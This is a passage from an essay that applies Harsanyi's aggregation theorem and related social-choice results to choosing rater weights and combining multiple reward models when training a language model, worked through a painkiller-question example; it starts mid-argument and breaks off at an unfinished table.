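If the reward makes no reversals on 300 independent unanimous pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that the true reversal rate on such pairs is below about 1%. The size of any reversal also matters. The curt refusal's lead of 0.02 is small compared with the range of 1.75 between the best and worst responses, but training with a τ of 0.02 would still more than triple the curt refusal's odds against the ordinary one. In the pooled fit for Ann and Ben, the coin flip's lead of 0.41 is nearly as large as the whole range of rewards, so Nascimento's bound barely limits how far the reward can be from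 a sum with nonnegative weights.

If the reward reverses the raters' unanimous preferences between sure responses, this suggests a problem with its features or the mix of training pairs, and the developer can try reweighting the pairs or using a more flexible model. If the reversals occur only for lotteries, the gaps between the reward's scores are wrong, and the developer needs the raters' choices between lotteries to correct them.

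## Choosing the weights and interpreting the sum

If a reward is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities and both weights are positive, it never goes against a preference they share. A developer could therefore give Ann's utility a hundred times the weight of Ben's and still pass every check for unanimity. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist, but the developer needs some other reason to choose one set over another.

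### What the weights decide

Suppose the developer puts a weight of w on Ann and 1 − w on Ben, with both people's utilities running from 0 to 1. The three responses then score

- full answer: w
- hedged answer: 0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.3w
- refusal: 1 − w

The refusal scores highest when w is below about 0.31, the hedged answer when w is between 0.31 and 0.86, and the full answer when w is above 0.86. The hedged answer therefore scores highest when Ann's weight is between 4/9 and 6 times Ben's.

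The KL penalty makes the trained model change gradually as w changes. If the model starts out equally likely to give each response and τ is 0.1, training with w at 0.25 makes it refuse 68% of the time and give the hedged answer 32% of the time, compared with 86% under equal weights.

These figures depend on the scales as well as the weights, since multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves every score the same. A w of 0.5 counts Ann and Ben equally only in the sense that moving either person from their worst response to their best adds the same amount to the score. The developer has to decide whether those two moves should add the same amount, and neither person's choices between lotteries provide evidence about that.

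The theorem takes one set of personal preferences and one collective ranking as given, and the weights describe how the two are related. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, therefore infer the weights from a planner's choices. They ask how much probability the planner would move from one person's best outcome to that person's worst in order to move a little probability from someone else's worst outcome to their best.

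A developer can use this idea to find the weights in an existing reward. Suppose a reward scores the full answer at 0.8, the hedged answer at 0.84 and the refusal at 0.2. The 40/60 lottery used earlier, which is worse than the hedged answer only for Ann, scores 0.44. That is 0.4 less than the hedged answer, and Ann's expected utility is 0.5 lower, so her weight is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The 90/10 lottery, which is worse only for Ben, scores 0.74. That is 0.1 less than the hedged answer, and Ben's expected utility is 0.5 lower, so his weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, a quarter of Ann's.

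Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the theorem assumes comparisons between people. Mongin (1994) recounts in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that the philosopher John Broome argues it does, because the collective must be able to rank any two lotteries, including pairs where one person gains and another loses. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi thought that a rational collective must act as if it had compared people's gains, even if it lacks the facts to do so properly. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a developer, because anyone who gives every response a score has set an exchange rate between Ann's gains and Ben's, knowingly or not.

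### Ways to set a common unit

A developer who wants to set that rate deliberately needs some basis for saying that a gain for Ann is as large as a gain for Ben. The choice can determine which response is best:

| Basis for the unit | What the developer treats as equal | Ann's weight divided by Ben's | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | Each person's step from worst response to best | 1 | Hedged answer |
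| Equal variance | The typical spread of each person's utilities | 0.91 | Hedged answer |
| Impartial observer | Gains that one observer would value equally in either person's place | 6.7 | Full answer |
| Money | A dollar to Ann and a dollar to Ben | 0.42 | Refusal |
| Noise | The smallest difference each person reliably notices | 0.41 | Refusal |
| Population share | Each user's step from worst response to best | 9 | Full answer |

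All the ratios are for utilities that run from 0 to 1. The ratios for equal ranges and equal variance follow from Ann's and Ben's utilities alone. The other four also depend on further facts or judgments, for which the table uses invented values explained below.

### Imagining being Ann or Ben

Harsanyi imagined an observer who has to rank the responses without knowing whether they will be Ann or Ben, with an equal chance of being either. If the observer turns out to be Ann, they will have her tastes as well as her circumstances. He thought preferences formed in this position are moral preferences, because they give everyone's interests equal weight.

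Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out what Harsanyi called the impartial observer theorem. If the observer maximizes expected utility and, when certain of being any given person, ranks lotteries as that person does, then the observer ranks lotteries by a sum of people's expected utilities.

The weights in this sum come from the observer's own scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the observer has to decide where the two ends of Ann's scale and the two ends of Ben's belong on it. For example, an observer might value the possible positions as follows:

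| | Full answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Being Ben | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

This observer thinks a refusal would be awful for Ann, but Ben would be fairly content with any of the responses. Ben's range is 0.15, so Ann's weight is about 6.7 times his (1/0.15), and the full answer narrowly wins. Another observer might value being Ben with the full answer at 0.4. Ben's range is then 0.5, and the hedged answer wins with an average of 0.8, against 0.7 for the full answer.

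Both observers are impartial and fully respect Ann's and Ben's preferences, but they disagree about how bad it is to be Ben when the model gives a full answer. Harsanyi assumed that all such observers would have the same preferences between being one person and being another, but *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have disputed this at length. Without this assumption, the thought experiment makes the developer's question more vivid but does not answer it.

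The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but reached a different rule. In his version, people who don't know their place in society choose the option whose worst position is best. With the first observer's numbers, the worst position is 0.75 under the full answer, 0.84 under the hedged answer and 0 under the refusal, so the hedged answer is best under Rawls's rule. The observer's equal chances of being Ann or Ben lead to a sum only if the observer also maximizes expected utility.

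Ann and Ben are raters, and neither is in pain, so someone who imagines being Ann imagines approving or disapproving of a message to a stranger. It seems more natural to imagine being the person who asked about the painkiller, or the users who will ask about it later. But then the developer should add up users' utilities, and raters' judgments are at best evidence about those utilities.

### Equal ranges and equal variance

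Most developers would prefer a rule that needs no imagined observer. The simplest such rule sets the utility of each rater's worst response to 0 and best response to 1, then adds the utilities across raters. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It limits how much any one rater can affect the total, however strongly they express themselves, and it uses only the choices between lotteries that the developer needs anyway.

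Its main weakness is that each person's scale depends on the two responses at its ends. Suppose the developer adds a fourth response to the list, a message that mocks the person for asking. Ann hates it, and on her original scale it would be at −1.5. Ben thinks it is halfway between the full answer and the refusal. With the mocking message at 0, Ann's other responses move up to 1, 0.96 and 0.6:

| | Full answer | Hedged answer | Refusal | Mocking message |
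|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, rescaled | 1 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.56 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The refusal now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed and the model would never send the mocking message. Ann has less influence over the choice among the other three responses because she dislikes the fourth so much.

The developer could instead equalize the standard deviations of each person's utilities, as Whitfill and Slocum do with the amounts their raters would pay. Over the original three responses, this gives Ann 0.91 times Ben's weight. A rare extreme affects the weights less under this rule. If the mocking message makes up 1% of the responses in the pool and the others are equally common, Ann's weight falls only to 0.83 times Ben's, and the hedged answer still wins.

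But the standard deviation depends on how often each response appears. In a pool with 45% full answers, 50% hedged answers and 5% refusals, Ann's weight is 1.5 times Ben's, because full and hedged answers are nearly equal in utility for her and far apart for him. A developer who samples more near-copies of one answer therefore changes the raters' weights, whereas weights set by equalizing the raters' ranges would stay the same.

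With either rule, the developer also has to decide whether to rescale each prompt separately. Doing so makes Ann's choice between two cover letters count as much as her choice between answers about painkillers, even if she said that the cover letters matter a fifth as much. Rescaling once over all prompts keeps her own priorities, but it gives each person a fixed total influence, divided among the prompts they care about. Suppose there are seven equally common prompts, and Ann cares only about the painkiller prompt while Ben cares about all seven equally. After each person's total range is set to 1, Ann's weight on the painkiller prompt is seven times Ben's, so the full answer wins.

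Some people may find that fair, since Ben also gets a say on six other prompts. It is harder to defend for a rater who would be almost equally happy with every response the model could give, because that rater still gets the full range from 0 to 1 and counts as much as someone with a great deal at stake.

### Axioms for equal ranges

Several economists have looked for principles that would lead to equal ranges. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one premise to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the collective must be indifferent too. To measure the strength of a person's preference, they match each lottery with a gamble between the person's best and worst outcomes that the person considers equally good. The strength is the difference between the two gambles'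 chances of the best outcome.

The proof takes one step for Ann and Ben. Switching from a refusal to the full answer moves Ann from her worst outcome to her best and Ben from his best to his worst. By this measure their preferences are equally strong, so the collective must be indifferent between the two responses. The full answer's score is Ann's weight and the refusal's score is Ben's, so the weights are equal. For larger groups, Karni and Weymark assume Independent Prospects, the condition that makes the weights unique. This lets them find a suitable conflict between any two people and show that all the weights are equal.

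Whether the premise is impartial depends almost entirely on how it measures strength. If Ben would hardly notice the difference between his best and worst responses while Ann would be distraught, it doesn't seem impartial to treat their preferences as equally strong. Karni and Weymark follow the economist Lionel Robbins in treating people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, which they adopt as an ethical principle rather than an empirical finding. The principle is respectable when citizens are deciding on a tax, since few people want officials to grade their capacity for happiness. It is less clearly right for a rating task, where a small range may mean only that the rater has no stake in the answer.

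Börgers and Choo use three axioms about how a planner's exchange rate between two people changes as preferences change:

- Separability: the rate between Ann and Ben depends only on their preferences, not on what other raters want.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant responses, those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others.
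- Anonymity: the rate doesn't depend on who holds which preferences.

The manufacturer's leaflet is redundant in this sense, because Ann and Ben each consider it as good as some lottery between the full answer and the refusal. If Ann comes to like the leaflet more, invariance requires her weight to stay the same.

The axioms are useful to a developer mainly for identifying policies that equal ranges exclude. A developer who gives extra weight to a rater with unusual views, to protect a minority, violates separability. One who gives raters less weight for having bad taste can satisfy separability but not invariance. Harsanyi's theorem allows both policies. A developer who wants either, for instance to give less weight to a rater who enjoys cruelty, has a reason to reject equal ranges. Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a possible description of a planner's behaviour and don't argue that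 planners ought to satisfy them. Their proof also requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people.

### Money, noise and political choice

Money can provide a common unit. If Ann would pay $5 to get the full answer instead of a refusal, and Ben would pay $12 to get a refusal instead of the full answer, the developer can multiply Ann's utilities by 5 and Ben's by 12. The refusal then scores 12 and the hedged answer 4.5 + 7.2 = 11.7. This method assumes that a dollar matters equally to both people, but a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person, and Ben may have named the larger amount because he is richer. A developer could correct for income, but only by deciding how much more a dollar is worth to someone poorer, which is another comparison between people.

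A developer who fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each rater and adds the results without rescaling has also chosen, perhaps without noticing, to measure each rater's reward in units of the noise in that rater's choices. In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in the smallest increments they could notice.

Ann's fitted rewards span 4.99 and Ben's span 4.89, so their weights would be nearly equal. If Ben then read the responses more carefully and his noise fell by a factor of 2.5, his rewards would span about 12.2. The refusal would then win, even if the developer corrected the spacing within each person's scale, and even though Ben's preferences had not changed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this approach has the same consequence for well-being, where a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement.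 Ben's careful reading may be a reason to trust his ratings, but it is a poor reason to give his interests more weight.

The developer could also openly treat the weights as a political decision, made by a vote, a public body or a panel of users. The panel might decide that every user should count equally and that equal ranges are fair enough. If 90% of users then share Ann's preferences and 10% share Ben's, Ann's weight is nine times Ben's and the full answer wins. At 80% the ratio is four and the hedged answer wins. Recruiting raters therefore sets weights too, and a company that recruits ten people like Ann for every one like Ben has decided how much each counts, even if it held no vote.

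A panel that prefers to compare people directly could ask a question from health economics. How many people like Ben would have to go from their worst response to their best to make up for one person like Ann going from best to worst? If the panel answers three, Ann's weight is three times Ben's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that this method builds in the assumption that benefits add up across people. The objection is good if the method is meant to support utilitarianism, but it matters less to a developer who has already accepted Harsanyi's premises and needs only the weights.

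Choosing the weights politically lets everyone see who chose them. But a majority can give a minority very little weight, and the theorem doesn't exclude this as long as the weight is positive.

### A rule for all possible preferences

Harsanyi's theorem lets the weights change whenever people's preferences do, so a developer could favour anyone by picking new weights each time. Mongin therefore studies a rule that produces a collective ranking for every possible combination of utility functions. The rule must satisfy Pareto indifference, and each ranking must satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The rule must also satisfy a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. Under this condition, the collective ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities people get from those two.

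Mongin proves that any such rule is a weighted sum, with the same weights for every set of individual preferences, if there are at least three outcomes, none of which is equivalent to a lottery over the others. The proof first shows that the collective ranking depends only on people's utilities. If two lotteries give people the utilities (0.9, 0.6) and (0, 1), the collective must always rank them the same way, regardless of what the lotteries contain or how people rank other lotteries. The rest of the proof applies the argument for a single set of preferences to one function that covers every set. If the rule must also treat people interchangeably, the weights are equal.

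This result supports equal weights much better than the original theorem does, but only for utilities in a common unit. Suppose the developer has no such unit, so the collective ranking must stay the same when one person's utilities are multiplied by any positive number. Let Ann's weight be a and Ben's b. The collective prefers the hedged answer to a refusal if 0.9a > 0.4b. Multiplying Ben's utilities by t changes the condition to 0.9a > 0.4bt, and a large enough t reverses the ranking. The ranking can stay the same for every t only if one of the weights is zero. Mongin proves in general that, with Strong Pareto in place of Pareto indifference, a rule of this kind must have a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the collective always shares.

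Relative utilitarianism avoids a dictator by giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue that this is unavoidable if comparisons between people rest only on their preferences. To find out whether Ann prefers the hedged answer to a refusal more strongly than Ben prefers the refusal, the developer has to compare both responses with other alternatives too. Their axioms keep most of Arrow's independence condition but drop the requirement that collective preferences stay the same when only the intensity of people's preferences changes.

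Any rule that sets the scale from people's preferences has to use some outcomes as reference points, and changing those outcomes can change the ranking, as adding the mocking message changed the best response. A developer who wants to avoid this without having a dictator must bring in a comparison from somewhere else, such as an observer's judgment, a price or a vote.

Mongin also finds that two common shortcuts to equal weights don't work. The first is to require the collective function to treat people symmetrically. But with a single set of preferences, the proof derives that function from the preferences, so it could be symmetric only by chance. The second is to rescale everyone's utilities until the weights are equal. For example, multiplying Ann's utilities by 0.8 changes her weight from 0.8 to 1. Because this can be done with any positive weights, it proves nothing about fairness.

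Karni and Weymark derive equal weights from a single set of preferences, which is a counterexample to Mongin's conclusion that equal weights require a condition linking different sets. Their derivation works because their premise specifies which conflicts between two people count as even. Mongin was still right that Harsanyi's premises have to be supplemented.

### The criticism by Sen and Weymark

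Even with agreed weights, a developer might be wrong to say that the model maximizes people's total welfare. Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi that expected-utility functions predict choices under risk but need not be used to measure welfare. For example, Ann's expected utility for the hedged answer is 0.9, but the answer's value to her is only 0.6 if welfare means preference strength.

The economist John Weymark developed the objection. Ann's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but other numbers can represent the same preferences. For example, replacing each lottery's expected utility U by e^U keeps every lottery in the same order. If the developer does this for Ann, Ben and the collective, the sum becomes a product:

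e^W = e^(0.5 × U_Ann) × e^(0.5 × U_Ben)

The product and the sum rank all lotteries the same way. Weymark concludes that the additive form depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent the preferences as numbers, so it can't show that social welfare is a sum of individual welfare.

The mathematics is right, but it gives the developer no extra freedom. The collective must still rank lotteries by the weighted sum, whatever the developer calls the numbers. Harsanyi made much the same reply to Sen, writing that if the planner will choose by the sum anyway, refusing to call the utilities welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

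That reply works for someone who only needs to rank lotteries, but it is weaker when the developer wants to say why the ranking is good. If utility is the square root of welfare, as in the earlier example, the sum favours people with less welfare. An egalitarian might like that, but a classical utilitarian would say the developer is maximizing the wrong total.

### Did well-being ever have a scale?

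Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was a right total to begin with. According to Greaves, people who spoke of well-being before decision theory roughly agreed on which lives were better than others, but their use of the term didn't determine how much better. Greaves compares this to asking whether a cubic box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary talk of bigger boxes doesn't determine which.

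If well-being is like this, Harsanyi chose expected utility from several permissible meanings, rather than confusing it with a definite quantity that utilitarians already had in mind. He showed that, given his premises, utilitarianism with weights is true on that meaning. Greaves thinks expected utility is a better choice than its rivals, such as counting the distinguishable states of happiness between two outcomes or reading happiness from some measurement of the brain. Neither of these has any guaranteed connection with how much an improvement matters, whereas expected utility comes from rankings of what is better for a person.

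Whether this works for Ann depends on how seriously we take her other answers. Greaves says little about asking people directly whether one improvement is larger than another, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the most general way to measure well-being. If Ann answers such questions consistently and her judgments put the hedged answer at 0.6, then 0.6 is a definite alternative to 0.9. But measurements of expected utility also vary with the method, which makes it easier to believe that there is no exact scale to find.

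Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers related defences. Broome and Risse identify a feature of expected-utility theory that Sen and Weymark had ignored, but Weymark thinks it gives no compelling moral reason to use these particular utilities. Broome also offers a defence of his own, but it needs a ranking of preference strengths in addition to Harsanyi's premises.

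Greaves also grants that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. Her argument concerns how far apart outcomes are on one person's scale, so it doesn't determine how much a unit on that scale counts against a unit on someone else's.

### Starting from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen while granting that welfare has its own scale. They begin with a classical utilitarian who knows each person's welfare and ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises, and prove that each person's welfare must then equal that person's expected utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

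Small transfers show why. If the outcomes vary finely enough, the utilitarian can take a little welfare from Ben and give the same amount to Ann. The total hasn't changed, so the collective is indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of expected utilities, so Ann's weighted gain in expected utility must equal Ben's weighted loss. This must hold however well off each of them was before the transfer, which is possible only if expected utility is linear in welfare, with every unit of welfare adding the same amount. Another version of the proof starts from lotteries, so it also applies to a finite list of responses.

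Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers, but the weights can still be unequal. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this a smaller problem than the one they have solved, though it is the larger one for a developer.

Their argument assumes that the utilitarian can extend the ranking at all. Suppose a utilitarian equates Ann's and Ben's welfare with their preference strengths. As shown earlier, the sum of strengths then ranks a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal above the hedged answer, although both raters prefer the hedged answer. This utilitarian can't both satisfy expected utility and respect that shared preference.

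So a critic who thinks that welfare and expected utility differ can reject the assumption for the same reason. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently reject it, and they know of no utilitarian who would call his premises irrelevant. Their argument therefore works against Sen's claim that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. It also shows that someone who insists on 0.6 as the measure of Ann's welfare from the hedged answer must give up collective expected utility, respect for unanimous preferences or ranking by total welfare, but it doesn't prove that the answer is worth 0.9 to her instead.

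All three positions concern a scale for how well someone's own life goes, but Ben's utilities measure how much he approves of messages to strangers. He may think a refusal is best because it protects the user or the company, or because he dislikes chatbots that give medical advice. Even if Greaves or Fleurbaey and Mongin are right about welfare, the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities doesn't measure the welfare of the person in pain, and probably doesn't measure Ann's or Ben's either. A developer can still defend the sum as a fair compromise between their judgments.

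### What to disclose about the weights

"We weighted all raters equally" is too vague for anyone to check. A developer should publish:

- who the raters are, how the developer recruited them, and what share of the total weight each group has
- how the developer put their utilities on a common scale, with the list of responses and prompts used to set it, and whether this was done for each prompt separately
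- the weights that the finished reward implies, measured with lotteries that matter to only one rater or group at a time
- how far the weights could change before the model's preferred response changes on important prompts
- who chose the weights, for what reason, and how raters and users can challenge them
- whether the developer claims that the sum measures welfare, and if so, whose

For the painkiller prompt, a useful statement could be short:

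We scaled each rater's utilities from 0 to 1 over these three responses and added them with equal weights, because we did not want to judge which rater had more at stake. The hedged answer stays best unless Ann's weight is more than six times Ben's or less than four ninths of Ben's. The utilities record what raters approve of, and we have not measured how users fare.

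## Adding several reward models with fixed weights

Even a developer with only one rater must choose weights. Ann may think a full answer is both more helpful and more dangerous than a refusal, and someone has to trade one quality against the other. Many developers train a separate reward model for each quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, then multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results, a method called linear scalarization. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a calibrated weighted sum as the common approach. For example, the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 combined automatic checks of correctness, learned reward models and an explicitly weighted reward for length.

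Harsanyi's theorem would justify these sums too if qualities could take the place of people.

### Treating objectives as people

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) makes this argument for algorithms that predict, for instance, whether a defendant will commit another crime. A designer may want the predictions to be both accurate and fair, and can measure each quality in many ways. Kinney imagines one agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure, and applies Harsanyi's premises to these agents and the designer. The designer's overall score must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

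Kinney applies this to COMPAS, a tool that courts have used in sentencing. Over 7,212 predictions from a Florida county, COMPAS scored −0.459 on a standard measure of accuracy and −0.145 on a measure of fairness, where zero is perfect on both. The fairness score reflects a gap in false alarms: COMPAS wrongly flagged nearly 44% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 29% of other defendants who did not. A hypothetical rival that scored −0.5 on accuracy and −0.05 on fairness would be 0.041 worse on the first measure and 0.095 better on the second. A designer who adds the two scores with fixed weights would prefer the rival if fairness had more than 0.43 times the weight of accuracy.

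Kinney claims only that the overall score must be a weighted sum, and leaves the weights to moral and political debate. Kinney also suggests that a designer could avoid a weighted sum by adopting Weak Pareto instead of Pareto indifference, but this concedes too much to the critics. De Meyer and Mongin's result implies that Weak Pareto also leads to a weighted sum whenever some lottery is better than another on every measure, and such pairs are easy to find.

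### Harsanyi's theorem for agents that act in steps

An AI agent collects rewards over a series of steps, and a developer usually wants one reward for each state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this case in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

In their setting, a policy is a rule that gives the chance of each action in each state. Each objective has its own reward function, and its score for a policy is the expected total reward over a run. Rewards that come later count for less, since the total multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The developer ranks policies using only these scores. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward on states and actions gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards:

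R(s, a) = w₁ × R₁(s, a) + … + wₖ × Rₖ(s, a)

They give two reasons why the original theorem doesn't simply carry over. As they state it, the theorem covers a finite set of outcomes, but an agent that never stops can have infinitely many possible runs. Harsanyi's Pareto condition also covers every lottery over outcomes, whereas an agent can only choose lotteries that some policy produces. For example, if every online order has a 1% chance of bringing the wrong tablets, no policy can order online and be certain of getting the right ones. Harsanyi's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes and only some of the lotteries are available.

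The result still holds because of the structure of the rewards. We can describe each policy by a list of numbers showing how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Every score is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the matching reward. If a policy gives every action some chance, we can adjust it slightly in any direction the environment allows. An adjustment that leaves every objective's score the same must also leave the single reward's score the same, because the ranking depends only on the objectives' scores. All the scores change in proportion to the adjustment, so this holds for large changes too. The single reward's score is therefore a linear function of the objectives' scores.

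This theorem assumes that some single reward matches the developer's ranking, and doesn't show that one should. Skalse and Abate use it mainly to show that, apart from degenerate cases, no reward on states and actions can rank policies by how they do on their worst objective, by how many thresholds they meet, by one objective subject to a minimum on another, or by objectives in strict order of priority.

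These results require the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Making a single policy optimal is much easier, since every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

They prove a similar limit for attitudes to risk. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then the totals they give to runs differ only in their zero point and unit. A developer therefore can't make an agent cautious about its total reward by redesigning the rewards for individual steps. Tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible past, are an exception. A chatbot's response is such an environment if we treat the text so far as the state. The developer scores the complete text at the end, and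 can apply any function to that score.

### Objectives with different time preferences

A single discount factor is a strong assumption for an agent with several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what happens without it, using a person who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

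| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the person will face the same table and put off work again. If they choose this way every day, they will play forever, which is the worst plan.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights fixes this in general. The premises are expected utility, Pareto indifference, and dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. Pitis also assumes that each objective affects the result and that objectives may have any time preferences. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the two objectives from tomorrow onwards. Seen from today, the first contributes w₁ × γ₁ × V₁ to the combined value and the second contributes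 w₂ × γ₂ × V₂. If the combination is itself an ordinary reward with discount factor γ, the same contributions must equal γ × w₁ × V₁ and γ × w₂ × V₂. So

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

With neither weight at zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After every step, each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts working, as planned. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective.

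The drawback is that the first day's priorities determine all later choices. Ten days in, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work. Pitis therefore suggests blending the inherited weights with fresh ones. In one calculation, a person gradually comes to value an occasional break, and 90% of each day's weights are inherited. The agent plays on the first day, works for the next 14, and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 if the agent never revises its plan.

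This problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that gets one score at the end of each response, but it does for an agent that reorders medicine if the developer wants it to please the user today and protect the user's health over the coming year. The developer can either give both objectives the same discount factor, in which case Pitis considers adding them with fixed weights justified, or let the weights depend on what the agent has already done.

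### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Ann's utility for the hedged answer comes from the odds at which she would give it up. Harmlessness has no preferences, so its utility can't be found this way. Kinney instead uses the designer's own utility function for each measure, which might rise steadily or flatten out once a prediction is accurate enough. The imagined agents' attitudes to risk are therefore all the designer's, and must be worked out separately for each measure.

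Developers who add the raw outputs of reward models skip that step. As in the example of the spelling mistake and the wrong medical advice, a large gap in harmlessness rewards may reflect only how easily raters can see which response is worse, rather than how much harm is at stake.

Some objectives also fail to rank lotteries by expected utility, even with a perfect scale. Suppose one prediction tool wrongly flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, and a second tool does the reverse. If the fairness score is minus the gap between the groups, each tool scores −0.2. If a court tosses a coin for each defendant to choose the tool, it wrongly flags 30% of each group, so the mixture scores 0. Averaging the two tools' scores gives −0.2, which is the wrong value for the mixture.

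When applied to objectives, Pareto indifference requires two lotteries to be equally good if they have the same average score on every objective. As in the fruit example, it makes no difference whether the good results occur together. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are both scored from 0 to 1. One model gives a response that scores 1 on both half the time, and 0 on both otherwise. Another model gives a response that scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Both models average 0.5 on each objective, so the developer has to be indifferent between them.

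Few developers would be indifferent to whether helpfulness and safety occur in the same response, even if the chances of each stayed the same. Clear instructions for making a poison do more damage than garbled ones, so helpfulness is valuable only in a response that is also safe. Decision analysts call a closely related indifference condition additive independence, and check it with a client before they add scores for separate qualities. Ignoring how good and bad results coincide is at least a serious moral position when the results affect different people, but for qualities of a text it is an assumption about how the qualities work together, and here it looks false.

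Kinney allows for such interactions by letting the designer add a utility function that depends on several measures, such as one that counts helpfulness only in safe responses. The theorem still applies, but it no longer supports adding the two original scores. A designer who can add any combination of measures as another objective can write almost any overall score as a weighted sum.

Kinney also considers Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's version of the egalitarian objection to judging lotteries before the outcome is known. Kinney accepts the objection for people, who bear their own losses, but thinks it doesn't apply to imaginary agents who each care about one measure. Although harmlessness can't suffer, a response that scores 0 on harmlessness goes to a real user, who isn't helped by a safe response to somebody else.

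### Three policies for the painkiller prompt

Suppose a developer scores three policies for the painkiller prompt. Each policy always gives the same response, and its scores are for helpfulness and harmlessness in that order:

- full answer: (1, 0)
- refusal: (0, 1)
- vague answer: (0.4, 0.4)

With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the vague answer always scores 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the vague answer never scores highest with nonnegative weights.

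A developer can mix policies. A model that gives the full answer half the time and refuses otherwise averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the vague answer on both objectives. If the averages are what matter, the weighted sum correctly excludes the vague answer. Critics of linear scalarization often treat this exclusion as a defect, since the vague answer is the only single response that balances the two objectives.

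If every response has to reach 0.3 on both objectives, the conclusion reverses, because the vague answer always passes and each response from the mixture fails on one of the two objectives. A user in pain who gets a refusal gains nothing from the full answer the previous user received.

Fixed weights can't express the second view. Suppose the developer scores each response by the lower of its two scores, giving 0 to the full answer, 0 to the refusal and 0.4 to the vague answer. The mixture is better than the vague answer on both averages, but the developer scores it 0.4 lower, a gap as large as the range of the developer's scores. By Nascimento's bound, the closest weighted sum with nonnegative weights, which gives all three responses the same score, must be off by 0.2 on at least one of them.

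These results depend on the scale used for each objective. If the developer replaces each score with its square root, the order on each objective stays the same, but the vague answer's scores become (0.63, 0.63). With equal weights, it now gets 0.63 and the other two responses get 0.5 each, so it wins. It also beats the mixture on both averages. On the new scale, a rise from 0 to 0.4 in the original score counts for more than a rise from 0.4 to 1. Comparisons of which response is more helpful can't show whether that is right.

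*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies a curve of this general kind to each reward before combining them, with the bend around a minimum acceptable level. According to the paper, a plain sum can hide a critically low score behind several slightly positive ones, and it also rewards further gains on objectives that are already satisfactory. A sum of transformed scores can still satisfy Harsanyi's premises, with the transformed scores as the utilities. The developer has in effect chosen an attitude to risk for each objective, and ought to defend that choice.

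### What the alternatives give up

A developer who rejects the weighted sum can choose among several other rules, and each gives up a different premise. In this table the model may mix the three responses in any proportions:

| Rule | Best policy for the painkiller prompt | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|
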